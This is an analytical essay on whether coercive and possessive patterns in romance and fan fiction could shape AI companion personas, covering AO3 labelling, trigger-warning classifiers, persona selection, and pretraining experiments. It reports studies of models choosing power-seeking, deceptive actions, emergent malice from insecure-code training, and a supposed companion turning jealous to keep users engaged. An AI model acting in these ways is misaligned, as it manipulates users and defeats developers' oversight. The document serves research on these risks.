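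Readers' expectations also matter. Kvistad (2026) argues that dark romances use echoes of fairy tales, Gothic fiction and conventional romance to signal whether a happy ending is coming, and that these signals shape how readers interpret the fear and doubtful consent that come before the ending. Readers who already know that a man is the future husband experience his threat differently from an identically worded threat in a thriller.

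### Jealous and possessive heroes

No one appears to have counted how often romance heroes are jealous, in any decade or subgenre. Ménard and Cabrera studied sex scenes. The 2016 comparison included "overprotective" as one of several traits that could mark a hero as an alpha male, but it had no separate category for jealousy.

Critics have written plenty about individual books. Speese cites Danielle Borgia's argument that Stephenie Meyer's *Twilight* uses the supernatural to romanticise an abusive relationship, and contrasts Maas's assertive heroines with the submissive ones in *Twilight* and in E. L. James's *Fifty Shades of Grey*. Critics like these argue from chosen scenes, which can establish that a particular hero is controlling but not that heroes in general are.

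One controlling hero can reach a very large audience, though. In the 2016 survey, 71% of the women had read the whole *Fifty Shades* trilogy. A single bestseller may have more influence on which patterns readers know best than a hundred ordinary romances in which nobody is jealous.

Kluger's examples suggest that a useful count would have to record possessive behavior separately from jealous feelings. Bourne is jealous almost at once. He starts fights with his business partners and with customers at his gaming club, and he tells his servants to spy on his wife. Haven, the hero of a novel published five years later, is jealous of his wife's business partner and imagines locking her in his bedroom, but he doesn't do it. Marking each hero only as "jealous" or "not jealous" would miss the main change between the two novels.

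The count would also have to record how the story treats the behavior. A simple tally of controlling heroes would count Tamlin and Bourne equally, since both try to control the women they love. But Tamlin loses Feyre, and Maas presents what he does as abuse. Bourne gets his happy ending after he repents, and MacLean surrounds his worst acts with signs that he is good at heart, such as his loyalty to former employees who needed work.

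### What happens to readers

Critics of romance and its defenders agree, on the whole, about what is in the books. Their disagreement is about readers.

For the case against rape-and-forgive novels, Klugman draws on the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon, who argued that pornography makes hierarchy sexy by showing women who want to be dominated. By the same reasoning, the heroine of these novels gets pleasure only by giving up her right to choose, and readers come to see this as normal. The novelist Jenny Crusie replies that this argument treats women as children who can't tell right from wrong, and calls the wish to protect them from such books paternalistic.

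Many readers sound like the people Crusie describes. Klugman quotes comments from romance blogs objecting to heroines who excuse everything, and to the idea that a cruel man can be "healed by the love of a good woman". One calls for a hero's castration. But these are readers who enjoy arguing about novels in public, and their criticism has gaps. One commenter praised alpha heroes who were rude but "not violent". The comment apparently equates rape with violence, so by its standard a hero who calmly ignored a refusal might be acceptable.

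Readers can also know that a pattern is unfair and still find it comfortable. The 2016 study suggests that familiar gender roles let readers become immersed in a story without having to think about the rules, even if they would reject those roles in their own lives. If so, readers can absorb a script while knowing that the story is fantasy, and evidence that they know this is not evidence that they don't absorb the script.

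In a thesis, Shoemaker looked for associations between romance reading and readers' beliefs by surveying women undergraduates at a university in Toronto. The first survey had 568 participants and the second had 601. Shoemaker asked how often they read romance, how long they had been reading it, and whether they believed that a good sexual relationship takes effort ("sexual growth") or depends on compatibility from the start ("sexual destiny"). Shoemaker also asked about sexual self-esteem, which is roughly how good a sexual partner a person thinks she is.

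Two results held up in both surveys:

| Association | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| Years of reading romance and belief in sexual growth | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Current reading frequency and sexual self-esteem | −0.20 | −0.21 |

Long-term romance readers were slightly more likely to think that sex improves with work, and frequent readers thought slightly less of themselves as sexual partners. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. That share was between 1% and 3% for years of reading and the belief that sex improves with work, and about 4% for reading frequency and sexual self-esteem.

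Neither result shows that the novels changed anyone. Women with low sexual self-esteem may read romance novels for reassurance, or a third factor, such as little sexual experience, may lead to both the reading and the low self-esteem. In the first survey, frequent reading was linked to low self-esteem only among women who had never had sex with a partner, although Shoemaker describes this difference as weak.

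The surveys don't support the idea that knowing a story is unrealistic protects the reader. On a scale from 1 to 7, the women in the second survey rated the realism of romance novels' sex scenes at 3.30 on average, slightly below the midpoint, and their usefulness for learning about sex at 4.16, slightly above it. Many of them may therefore have thought they could learn from scenes they didn't quite believe. Shoemaker expected frequent reading to go with low self-esteem mainly among women who found the scenes realistic, but the link was stronger among those who found them unrealistic. Perhaps they were comparing their own lives with an ideal they knew to be out of reach. The effect is small and needs to be replicated.

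Readers who describe their own experience are often more positive. In a 2009 study by Anderton, which Shoemaker cites, over 75% said that romance had improved their sex lives. Anderton recruited from online romance groups, which probably include few people whom the books had made miserable.

Shoemaker did not ask about coercion or jealousy. A woman could believe firmly in sexual growth and still think that a jealous boyfriend is a devoted one, and these surveys wouldn't show it. The evidence here doesn't show whether romance novels teach women to accept controlling men. Crusie's view fairly describes how many readers talk about the books and is a good reason not to assume harm, but it can't establish that the books have no effect on readers' expectations.

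The dispute matters less for a language model than it might seem. The first premise of the argument about companions is that popular fiction contains regular patterns. That can be true even if every human reader is skeptical of the books, and the readers' skepticism is not part of the text.

### Which patterns anyone has counted

| Pattern | Kind of romance | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual acts follow the expected order | Prize-winning contemporary novels, 1989–2009 | Counted: 90% of 46 scenes |
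| The man starts the encounter | The same novels | Counted: 54%, from too few scenes to be sure that men lead |
| The hero physically dominates the heroine | Favourites of convention readers in 2016 | Counted: 27 of 42 novels, by one coder |
| Characters put consent into words | Dark and contemporary romance | Counted: more often in dark romance (Hernandez) |
| The hero rapes the heroine and she forgives him | Mainly historical and series romance, 1970s and 1980s | Many examples, no rate |
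| The story treats consent as a central theme | Romantasy, 2011–2025 | Close reading of 34 books (Niebling) |
| The hero is jealous or possessive | All kinds | Individual examples, no rate |

Some of the apparent decline in coercion from the 1970s to the 2020s may come from a change in which books scholars chose to read. The evidence about the 1970s comes largely from historical romances, the evidence about 1989 to 2009 from contemporary ones, and the evidence about the most recent years from romantasy. The researchers also tended to leave out the books where coercion was most likely. Ménard and Cabrera excluded historical romances because they wanted novels that reflected current sexual customs, and Niebling excluded dark romance.

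Forced seduction probably did become rarer in mainstream romance. Klugman, Kluger and Book Riot all describe the change, and some novelists have explained why they made it. But dark romance still uses a version of the old plot, often with a content warning at the front, while romantasy heroes increasingly ask for consent. A large collection of romance from every decade would contain the older forced seductions alongside the scenes that later authors wrote to replace them.

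## How fan archives write and label doubtful consent

Fan fiction is amateur writing about characters from existing books, films, television shows and games. Writers usually label what their stories contain, including doubtful consent, so researchers can use the labels to count some things that they would have to read a published romance to find. The labels can also show whether a writer noticed that the consent was doubtful, which is often unclear in a romance novel.

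Archive of Our Own (AO3) is a non-profit website run by fans under a parent body, the Organization for Transformative Works (OTW). According to OTW (2026), it had 6,598 works and 347 users when it opened to the public in 2009. In late October 2026 it had 18.82 million works, 12 million users and more than 83,250 fandoms, which are communities that form around a particular source such as *Star Trek*.

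### Ratings, warnings and free tags

Authors on AO3 rate each work General Audiences, Teen and Up, Mature or Explicit, or leave it Not Rated. By default, readers see a banner about adult content before they can open a Mature, Explicit or Not Rated work. The volunteers who enforce the rules check only whether a work needs that banner, so they won't make an author change Mature to Explicit.

Four subjects require a warning: rape or other non-consensual sex, sex involving characters under 18, graphic violence, and the death of a major character. An author whose work contains one of them can apply the matching warning or opt out by choosing the label "Creator Chose Not To Use Archive Warnings". AO3 (2025) explains in a policy post that a work with this label may contain any of the four, and that people read it at their own risk. An author might choose it to keep a character's death a surprise.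 The label "No Archive Warnings Apply", when used alone, means that the work contains none of the four subjects or mentions them only briefly.

AO3 requires its Rape/Non-Con warning only for scenes that take place in the story, not for events that characters refer to. It doesn't require the warning for dubious consent, or "dubcon", and gives as examples plots in which a drug or a threat of death compels two characters to have sex. Fanlore's *Dub-con*, an entry in a wiki about fan culture, applies the term to consent that is unknown, uncertain or obtained in questionable circumstances, and notes that many of these plots would be rape in real life. Homosaurus' *Rape/non-con (Content warning)* (2022), an entry in a vocabulary for libraries, puts dubious consent under the same heading as rape, so a story could come under the rape warning in a library catalogue and not need that warning on AO3.

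Authors can add more detail in optional free tags, which AO3 calls additional tags. They can write whatever they like there, such as "slow burn" or "jealousy". Volunteers called tag wranglers link tags that mean the same thing, so a reader who searches for one also finds the others. OTW reported that the wranglers sorted over 600,000 tags in October 2025.

AO3 relies on readers to report missing warnings but asks them not to go looking for mistakes. If an author ignores a request to add a warning, volunteers apply the opt-out label, not the specific warning. The Rape/Non-Con count may therefore never include a story, even after a reader reports its rape scene.

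### What the counts show

AO3's own figures for warnings are from October 2012, when AO3 (2012) counted just over 8,600 works with the Rape/Non-Con warning out of 459,655, or 1.9%. It was the rarest of the four warnings. The most recent estimate for the whole archive seems to be a fan's analysis, *[Fandom stats] Warnings, triggers, and squick* (2015), which put the violence and death warnings at close to 5% of works each and Rape/Non-Con at roughly half that. At 2.5%, about 470,000 works would carry the warning today, but the rate may have changed in eleven years.

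The same analysis looked at "Consent Issues", a broad tag under which the wranglers had grouped "Rape", "Dubious Consent" and many related tags. Fewer works used any of these tags than used the Rape/Non-Con warning, even though the tags cover more kinds of story. This is probably because authors have to choose something from the list of warnings when they post a work, whereas free tags are optional. Dubious consent is probably more common than its tags suggest.

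No one appears to have published an archive-wide count for jealousy or possessiveness. One difficulty is that authors often tag these traits by character. For example, AO3 lists 117 works under "Jealous Fox Mulder", after the FBI agent in *The X-Files*. A total would have to combine all such tags without counting any work twice. It would still group a Mulder who sulks with one who reads his partner's messages, although only the second is possessive.

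Tag counts can be too low or too high. They can be too low because of the opt-out label, which around a quarter of works carried in 2012. The true share of works containing rape could have been anywhere from about 2%, if none of those works contained it, to about 27%, if all of them did. The low end is much more likely, because authors opt out for many reasons. Some may have done so by accident, since readers told destinationtoast, a fan who compiles statistics, that the posting form ticked that box by default.

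Overcounting happens because AO3's labels mean only that a work "may contain" something. The volunteers never remove a warning, even if the story doesn't contain what it warns about, and some authors tag scenes they plan but never write. A label also applies to a whole work, so a novel-length story with one coercive scene counts the same as a short story that consists of nothing else.

Labelling habits may also change over time. About 3.7% of works carried the graphic violence warning in 2012, compared with 7.3% of the 7.9 million works that Wolska, Schröder and colleagues (2022) collected from the archive in *Trigger Warnings*. The counts don't show whether the stories became more violent or authors became more careful about warning readers.

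### Turning tags into data

Wolska and colleagues built the first of the Webis trigger-warning corpora, which are large collections of fan fiction with standardised labels for content that might distress readers. They wanted to know whether a program could assign these warnings from a story's text.

They began with violence. They used works with the graphic violence warning as positive examples and works marked "No Archive Warnings Apply" as negative ones, and they kept the clearest cases by comparing the works' other tags. Then they trained programs to tell the two groups apart and measured the results with a score called F1:

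F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged works that had the label, and recall is the share of labelled works that the program flagged. A perfect program scores 1 on both. These programs scored between 0.585 and 0.798, and in a later version of the study Wolska, Wiegmann and colleagues reached 0.8 to 0.9. The scores would probably be lower on the archive as a whole, where many stories are less clear-cut.

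Wiegmann, Wolska and colleagues (2023), in *Trigger Warning Assignment as a Multi-Label Document Classification Problem*, extended the method to 36 labels, including sexual abuse, which they took from warning lists published by eight universities. Writers on AO3 had used 9.7 million different tags, too many to sort by hand, so the researchers sorted the 2,000 most common, which made up just over half of all the tags on works. For many of the rest, they relied on the tag wranglers' work. Once a researcher had decided that the tag "Abuse" meant abuse, a program could give the same label to the tags that wranglers had filed under it. This covered 41 million of the 53 million tags on works, and the program's choices matched the researchers' own about 95% of the time in two samples.

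They then selected 1.09 million works for their experiments, of which 125,428 (11.5%) had the sexual abuse label. This is much higher than the roughly 2% for AO3's Rape/Non-Con warning, but the two figures aren't comparable, because the label also covers harassment, stalking and voyeurism, and the researchers had left out about 4.7 million works with no warning labels. The same works make up 1.6% of the full collection of 7.9 million, but this understates how common such works are, because the selection also dropped many works for other reasons, such as being very short or having few readers. None of the 36 labels covers jealousy or possessiveness, so the corpus can't show how often fan fiction contains a lover like Rowan, the invented companion who objects to an evening with friends.

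The best of the four programs they tested had an overall F1 of 0.52, with 0.88 for explicit sex but only 0.39 for sexual abuse. Its recall across all the labels was 0.40, so it missed 60% of the warnings that authors had given. *FoSIL at PAN'23* (2023), an entry in a competition on a similar task with 32 labels, scored a similar 0.54. Explicit sex is probably easy to detect because it has its own vocabulary, whereas a coerced scene may use nearly the same words as a wanted one and differ because of a threat made three chapters earlier.

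Today's language models would probably do better than these programs, but the labels limit how high anyone can score. *PAN23 Trigger Detection*, the description of the competition's data, makes clear that the labels record what each author thought the work contained. If a program correctly recognises coercion that the author didn't label, the scoring counts that as a mistake.

Readers also disagree about where warnings belong. In *If there's a Trigger Warning, then where's the Trigger?*, Wiegmann, Rakete and colleagues (2024) had three readers judge whether each of 4,135 five-sentence passages from the corpus needed a particular warning. All three said yes for 9% of the passages and no for 54%, and split on the rest. Their agreement averaged 0.35, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The programs in the study, including GPT-4, mostly averaged 60% to 70%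 accuracy on tests where guessing would give 50%, and made more mistakes on the passages that divided the readers.

The eight warnings in that study included death, violence and misogyny but nothing sexual, so the study doesn't show how well people agree about consent. For dubcon, people would probably agree no better than they did about those warnings, since the category exists for borderline cases.

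The Webis labels also allow comparisons of how popular different kinds of story are. Kovacs, Kazemian and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems*, counted "kudos", AO3's version of likes, on 306,111 works. The average was 150, and works with the sexual abuse label had about 19 more than works without it. Explicit sex may explain some of this difference, so it doesn't show that readers are looking for coercion. Works with explicit sex had about 35 more kudos than those without, and around 60% of the works that Wiegmann and colleagues labelled for sexual abuse were also sexually explicit. The fan analysis from 2015, which found a similar pattern for the Rape/Non-Con warning, suggested that readers may also be rewarding authors for taking on a difficult subject or for showing a favourite character recover.

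### Why Popova calls dubcon resistance

Readers can learn little from a label about how a story handles doubtful consent. Milena Popova's book *Dubcon* (2021) studies this through close reading, interviews and observation of fan communities. Popova starts from Nicola Gavey's argument that ordinary ideas about sex act as scaffolding for rape, and asks whether fans can use stories to weaken those ideas.

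The book's title comes from an AO3 tag in which an author calls the consent in a story slightly dubious and adds that both characters wanted the sex. In *Consent Isn’t Clear-Cut. Fanfiction Can Help*, Popova points out that this author has separated consent from wantedness, a distinction that researchers in psychology and law have struggled with for decades. Popova's standard for real consent is demanding: "never having sex again has to be a meaningful, available option". Many ordinary marriages would fail it, which seems to be part of Popova's point.

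The **Omegaverse** is a shared fictional setting in which biology makes some people dominant ("alphas") and others submissive ("omegas"). Gagnon and Simon long opposed the idea that anatomy is destiny, but in these stories it is true. When an omega refuses an alpha, or an alpha stops to ask for consent, they go against what everyone around them considers natural, so the reader can see the sexual script instead of taking it for granted.

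Popova reads three early Omegaverse stories closely. One follows the setting's conventions, one reverses them, and one pushes them to an extreme. In an article on the same genre, Popova (2018) argues that the Omegaverse offers ways for couples to negotiate meaningful consent even though their society remains unequal. An alpha can learn not to treat an omega's biology as consent, even though the characters can't abolish the two roles.

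The other main example is arranged marriage. Popova compares two fan stories about Thor and Loki, the brothers from Marvel's films and comics, with romance novels that use the same plot. Thor has less power in one story and Loki in the other. In the romance novels, the heroine usually has less power and also has to do the emotional work of figuring out what her husband feels. In both fan stories, the more powerful partner does that work, which is a change from the plot that the romance readers surveyed in 2016 still favoured.

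Popova calls all this "discursive resistance", which means using words to challenge ideas that words have made seem natural. The doctoral thesis behind the book describes it as a form of activism, though one that fans direct mostly at one another and at beliefs they have absorbed themselves, not at the general public. This resistance includes both the stories and their tags. An author who writes "dubcon" at the top of a story tells readers what is coming and lets them decide whether to go on, which Popova sees as fans practising consent as well as writing about it.

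The evidence that any of this affects people's lives comes mainly from eight interviews at a fan convention. More than one fan said that stories had helped them handle similar situations, for example by showing them how to talk about consent or that "no" was a valid answer. These accounts are believable, but people who travel to a convention are probably more committed than the average reader. Someone who had learned from dubcon to put up with a controlling partner might not be there, or might not describe it that way.

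A reviewer in the *Journal of Popular Romance Studies* praises the book *Dubcon* but calls its case studies "incredibly narrow" because each relies on two or three stories or a single couple. The reviewer adds that fan fiction changes quickly and that a broader survey might have strengthened the argument. The two chapters on Omegaverse and arranged marriage discuss five stories in total. AO3 had over five million works in August 2019, nearly 1.6 million of them rated Mature or Explicit.

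Five good examples are enough to show that fan fiction can examine consent under unequal power, but not that most dubcon stories do. Popova credits only "at least parts of" the community with resisting the usual ideas. She chose the five stories for their treatment of power, and many others may simply use the inequality to make a scene exciting. A language model would learn from the ordinary stories along with the exceptional ones, so the question about companions depends on what a typical dubcon story does. Nobody seems to have taken a random sample to find out.

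### Depicting coercion and endorsing it

A story depicts coercion if one character coerces another. It endorses coercion if the story as a whole presents it as acceptable, for example as proof of love. Maas's series as a whole depicts Tamlin's control of Feyre without endorsing it. Readers judge whether a story endorses coercion by who suffers, what the narrator notices and how the story ends. On AO3 they can also use the tags and the author's notes.

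Take an invented story called "The Winter Treaty". Edda has married Lord Corin to end a war and now lives in his castle. In chapter four she is writing to her sister:

> Corin took the letter from her hand and dropped it in the fire. "You have me now," he said. "Who else do you need to write to?" Edda watched the paper curl. She told him he was right, and when he kissed her she let him.

The author has tagged the story "Arranged Marriage", "Dubious Consent", "Possessive Behavior" and "Corin Is Not The Love Interest". A note above the chapter reads: "Corin thinks this is romantic. Edda says yes because the pass is snowed in and he has the only keys. She gets out in chapter nine."

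Readers who see the tags and the note will recognise a frightened woman humouring a man she can't escape. Without them, the passage could come from a love story about a lonely bride and her adoring husband. Corin isolates Edda, she tells him he is right, and the scene ends in a kiss. Corin's question is also close to Rowan's "Who else will be there?"

Some of the lost information is also in the story itself. A reader who has the earlier chapters may remember the snow and the keys, and one who reaches chapter nine will see Edda leave. But the author's judgement that her consent was doubtful may appear only in the tags. The most is lost when someone takes a short passage out of the story without its labels, because the reader then has neither the plot nor the author's judgement to correct the impression it gives.

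The labels don't always condemn what they describe, though. Suppose the author had tagged the same passage, word for word, "Soulmates" and "Protective Corin", and written in the note that every woman deserves a husband like this. Removing those labels would remove an endorsement. Or suppose the tags on the same passage included "Dubious Consent" and the note read, "I know he's awful, I just love this trope." This author enjoys the scene as a fantasy without recommending it as a way to live. A dubcon tag shows that the author recognised the doubt about consent, but it doesn't show what the author thinks of Corin.

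## How fiction in training data could shape a persona

Love stories have been in the training text of language models since 2018, when OpenAI trained the first GPT on BookCorpus, a collection of free, self-published books from the website Smashwords. Romance is its largest genre. Bandy and Vincent (2021), in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, obtained the original files and counted 2,881 romances among 11,038 books, or 26.1%. Many of the books were duplicates, leaving 7,185 different ones. Romance also had a larger share of BookCorpus than of the full Smashwords catalogue.

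BookCorpus is now mainly of historical interest. It has about 985 million words, while companies train current models on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from the web.

### Love stories in newer training text

Court records show that Meta trained its Llama models on much larger collections of books, including Books3 and the pirate library Library Genesis. Elkins (2026), in *The AI-Fiction Paradox*, puts the fiction in Books3 at roughly 60,000 works, from books by Nobel laureates to romance novels and self-published erotica. In one internal exchange, Meta staff described books as "actually more important than web data". Elkins points out that the records don't show which genres made the books valuable, or whether fiction contributed to their value at all.

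Other companies have used similar sources. Mazières and Poibeau, in *Canons in the Shadows*, note that the Chinese company DeepSeek cites pirate libraries among its training data and that a lawsuit revealed similar use by Anthropic. They add that most companies avoid acknowledging it. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) offers circumstantial evidence that three closed models learned from complete copies of books, since the models could recite passages mostly missing from two large collections of web text.

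Fan fiction reached the models through the web. The Organization for Transformative Works said in *AI and Data Scraping on the Archive* that text from its fan fiction site, AO3, was in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many companies train on. In December 2022 it asked Common Crawl not to collect the site again, but it could not remove what was already there. Earlier, a writing tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3 had reproduced the conventions of the Omegaverse, a fan fiction genre. UBC Allard School of Law's *AO3 vs AI* says people concluded from this that the model had learned from sites like AO3. That is plausible, but the model could also have learned the conventions from wikis and forums where fans explain them.

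In April 2025 someone using the name nyuuzyou copied much of the archive and posted it on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and data. nyuuzyou's *Dataset Card for Archive of Our Own (AO3)* lists about 12.6 million works, with their full text, ratings and warnings. OTW celebrated the archive's 15 millionth work the next month, so the copy covered roughly five sixths of it. Fanlore's *Theft of Fanworks Perpetrated by nyuuzyou* records that the datasets had been deleted or disabled by April 23 because of takedown notices. The episode shows how easily one person can copy the archive, but it doesn't show that any company trained on the copy.

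Nobody outside the companies that make the leading closed models can say what share of the training text is romance, whether fan fiction remained after web pages were cleaned, or how many times a model was trained on it. The Allen Institute for AI, by contrast, publishes the text it uses to train OLMo 3. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) reports that 33 million of OLMo 3's roughly 3.89 billion pretraining documents, or about 0.85%, are labeled "Literature". Some of those documents are probably about literature rather than works of fiction.

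So the argument's second premise, that such fiction is in the training text, holds for several named models and probably for most others. It is harder to tell whether less than 1% of the text could have much effect.

### Why a small share can matter

A model draws more on some parts of its training text than others depending on the words in the chat, and some words are far more common in fiction than elsewhere. An example with invented numbers shows how much difference this can make.

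Suppose that fiction makes up 0.5% of the passages in the training text. A declaration of love appears in 2% of passages of fiction (a probability of 0.02) but in only 0.01% of other passages (0.0001). Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a passage containing such a declaration is fiction:

P(fiction | declaration) = (0.005 × 0.02) / (0.005 × 0.02 + 0.995 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.50

The declaration raises the probability that the text is fiction from one in 200 to one in two, because declarations are 200 times as common in fiction as elsewhere, enough to offset fiction's rarity.

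Now suppose that the reply after a declaration is possessive 20% of the time in fiction and 2% of the time elsewhere. A model that has learned these proportions should predict a possessive reply with probability

0.50 × 0.20 + 0.50 × 0.02 = 0.11

or 11%. Without the declaration, the weights are 0.005 and 0.995 instead of 0.50 and 0.50, and the result is about 2%. So if a user tells Rowan "I love you" and then mentions an evening with friends, the jealous answer could be about five times as likely as it would have been without the declaration, even though 99.5% of the training text is not fiction.

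The result is very sensitive to the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Probability of fiction | Possessive replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 11% |
| Fiction is 1.9% of the text, not 0.5% | 79% | 16% |
| Declarations are ten times as common outside fiction | 9% | 4% |
| Possessive replies follow 5% of the time in fiction, not 20% | 50% | 4% |
| The chat also has a layout that is 50 times rarer in fiction | 2% | 2% |

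*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) used a program to sort a cleaned portion of Common Crawl by type of page and found that creative writing made up about 1.9%. That share falls to 1.3% or rises to 5.4%, depending on which of two popular quality filters a developer then applies. An assumption of 0.5% is therefore on the low side for web text.

Nobody has measured the 20%, since no one appears to have counted jealous or possessive lovers in romance or fan fiction. If such lovers are rare, the effect nearly disappears.

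The last row of the table is probably the most important for companions. A chat contains many cues besides the declaration. Some suggest that the text isn't fiction, such as the format, since novels rarely consist of alternating messages between a user and an AI. Others suggest that it is, such as a character description that reads like the back cover of a romance, or a user who narrates actions as well as speech. The same companion could therefore behave quite differently with a user who writes scenes than with one who chats as if by text message.

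### The persona selection model

The example treats fiction as a single kind of text, but a companion replies as one particular character. In *The Persona Selection Model*, a post on Anthropic's research blog, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out the case for persona selection, an idea they don't claim as their own. They argue that a language model learns many characters in pretraining, because predicting what people will say requires some model of what those people want and believe, and that post-training then selects one character, which they call the Assistant.

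To predict what a training example will do, they ask what sort of character would give that reply. In symbols,

P(character | training examples) ∝ P(character) × P(training examples | character)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The first term on the right comes from pretraining, and the second shifts weight towards characters who would have given the replies that the company rewarded. Marks and colleagues think it goes somewhat too far to say that post-training does nothing else.

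The theory predicts that training Rowan to express affection could also produce jealousy. Suppose the company rewards "I'll miss you tonight", which either an easygoing or a jealous partner might say. If many lovers in the training text say both "I'll miss you" and "Who else will be there?", rewarding the first line could make the second more likely, even if none of the rewarded examples contained jealousy. Rewarding "have fun" as well should help, because jealous characters are less likely to say it. Nobody appears to have tested this.

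The theory explains some results that are otherwise strange. In one, researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and it began to produce statements about wanting to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. A programmer who sabotages code is more likely than most to be malicious, so the training favored malicious characters. When the researchers changed the training prompts to ask for insecure code, the same code no longer had this effect, because writing what someone has asked for isn't a sign of malice.

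Chatbots also sometimes describe themselves as if they were human characters. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. It is hard to see why a company would have trained it to say this.

Some evidence also comes from inside the networks. Marks and colleagues describe work by Wang and colleagues, who found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that grew stronger after training on bad behavior. Adjusting the pattern made the model's replies more or less harmful. The same pattern was active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. This is about the most direct evidence connecting characters in text with a chatbot's behavior, although the quotations may not have come from novels.

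Lu and colleagues found a direction in models' internal activity that separates the Assistant from other characters, both before and after post-training. Emotional conversations could move a model away from the Assistant end, and its behavior became less like the Assistant's. Because companion chats contain a lot of emotional conversation, the post-training that makes an assistant polite may influence a companion less, and characters from pretraining may have more influence.

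Some traits also seem to carry over from pretraining in a form that researchers can manipulate. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) studies "persona vectors", directions in a network's activity that correspond to traits. The researchers took vectors from snapshots of OLMo 3 during pretraining and added them to a fine-tuned version of the model. For one trait, vectors from the first 1.25 trillion tokens had no reliable effect, but those from about 3 trillion tokens onward clearly increased the trait in its replies, so the fine-tuned model still used something it had learned in pretraining.

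All this is decent evidence that assistants reuse characters from their training text. But Marks and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may find reused patterns more easily than new ones, which would make the theory seem better supported than it is. Their examples are mostly about assistants and villains, none about a jealous lover.

They also don't settle how much of a model's behavior the persona explains. On one view, the network only runs the character, much as an operating system runs a program, so anyone who fully understood the character could predict the behavior. On the opposite view, the network has goals of its own and is playing the character.

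An intermediate view is that post-training teaches the network to switch between characters. Marks and colleagues give the example of a company that trains a model to maximise engagement. The model might learn to change persona until it finds one that the user responds to, even though no persona has the goal of keeping the user engaged. Rowan could become jealous in this way because jealous replies keep a user typing. Fiction would then have supplied the jealous character and the company's reward would have brought it out, so both would have caused the jealousy.

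They also consider that a model might simulate a whole story, not just a character. A love story usually needs an obstacle, so an easygoing Rowan might turn jealous after three weeks because nothing has gone wrong yet. This would be fairly easy to check, since jealousy would increase with the length of the relationship even if the user's behavior stayed the same.

### An experiment on text about AI

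In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) varied pretraining text to test whether it shapes a model's persona. They compared 6.9-billion-parameter models whose training text about AI systems differed. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of longer, higher-quality material.

The researchers trained one model on ordinary text and another on ordinary text without documents about AI or stories about sinister machines such as HAL 9000. A third model got ordinary text plus documents in which AIs misbehave, and a fourth got ordinary text plus documents in which AIs face the same temptations and behave well. The added documents made up about 1% of the training text. Other language models wrote them in formats such as news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and science fiction passages.

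Each of the test's 4,174 questions described a situation the model faced as an AI and offered two actions. One was misaligned, meaning it served the AI's own power or survival against the wishes of the people in charge. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it follow the AI's own. The misalignment score is the percentage of questions on which the model picked the misaligned action.

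The researchers then gave all four models the same post-training, with about 2.15 million example conversations followed by training on pairs of better and worse replies. These are the scores on the 2,671 questions that matched the added documents:

| Training text | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 34% |
| Documents about AI removed | 31% | 28% |
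| Misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 21% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 9% |

Memorised answers don't fully explain the fall from 45% to 9%. The score also fell from 40% to 6% on the other 1,503 questions, for which the researchers had written no documents.

Post-training weakened the effect but did not remove it. The scores in the last column come from models instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless. Without that instruction, the model trained on ordinary text scored 35% and the one trained on text about well-behaved AIs scored 13%, a gap of 22 percentage points, compared with 36 before post-training. The advantage of removing documents about AI shrank proportionally more, from 14 points to 4.

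The evidence that bad examples do harm is much less clear. A model that guessed on every question would score 50%, so 45% and 51% are both close to guessing. Adding documents about misbehaving AIs made no difference on the questions without matching documents. After post-training, the model trained with those documents did better than the one trained with ordinary text, perhaps because bad behavior is easier to train out of a model that has learned to recognise it. But when the researchers added the same kind of documents only in a short stage at the end of pretraining, the score rose to 74%, and it was still 43% after post-training. Tice and colleagues can't fully explain why the timing matters so much.

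Training on well-behaved AIs lowered scores for manipulativeness and callousness on a personality test but hardly changed broad traits such as agreeableness. The models' average scores on general ability tests fell by 2 to 4 percentage points.

The study has other limits. The researchers trained each version only once, so they couldn't measure how much two models trained on the same text would differ by chance. They tested the models by having them choose between two written options, which is very different from conversation. The post-training was simpler than what leading companies do, and its safety examples were mostly about people misusing AI, not about AIs seeking power. Better-matched post-training might have closed more of the gap.

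### From AIs to lovers

The experiment makes it much more believable that a persona can take on behavior from pretraining text, but it doesn't show that a companion takes on the behavior of lovers in novels.

One difference is that the added documents were about AIs and the test told the model that it was an AI, whereas the lovers in romance novels are usually people. A companion description that begins "You are Rowan, a friendly AI" resembles the added documents, while one that begins "You are Rowan, a chef who has fallen in love with the user" resembles the novels. Any carry-over from romance could therefore depend on the description's wording, and it might be weakest in a companion that keeps describing itself as an AI.

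The documents were also unusually direct. They explained what the AI did and why it rejected the alternative, whereas a novelist doesn't normally explain why the hero asked who else would be there. There were about 2,800 documents on average for each matching question.

Tice and colleagues also tested stories, and the results cast some doubt on the argument about fiction. They rewrote public-domain novels to include a kind and loyal AI, giving Huckleberry Finn, for example, an AI companion. They also added 28,872 stories about a virtuous character whose name was a special symbol. Both sets lowered the misalignment score far less than the direct documents did, even though the rewritten novels came to about 880 million tokens. The researchers suggest this is because most of the words in a story are about plot, scenery and other characters.

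That explanation applies less well to romance, which is mostly about how two people treat each other. The test may also have missed what the model learned from the stories. A story about a kind companion on a raft has little bearing on whether an AI should let its developers switch it off, but it might have made the model a better friend, which the researchers didn't test.

The model trained on stories about the virtuous character scored better than the model trained on ordinary text when the researchers told it that it was that character. This might mean that models learn behavior as part of a role, so a model told to be a lover would behave like the lovers it has read about. But the researchers had also removed documents about AI from that model's training text, which improves the score by itself, so the result is only suggestive.

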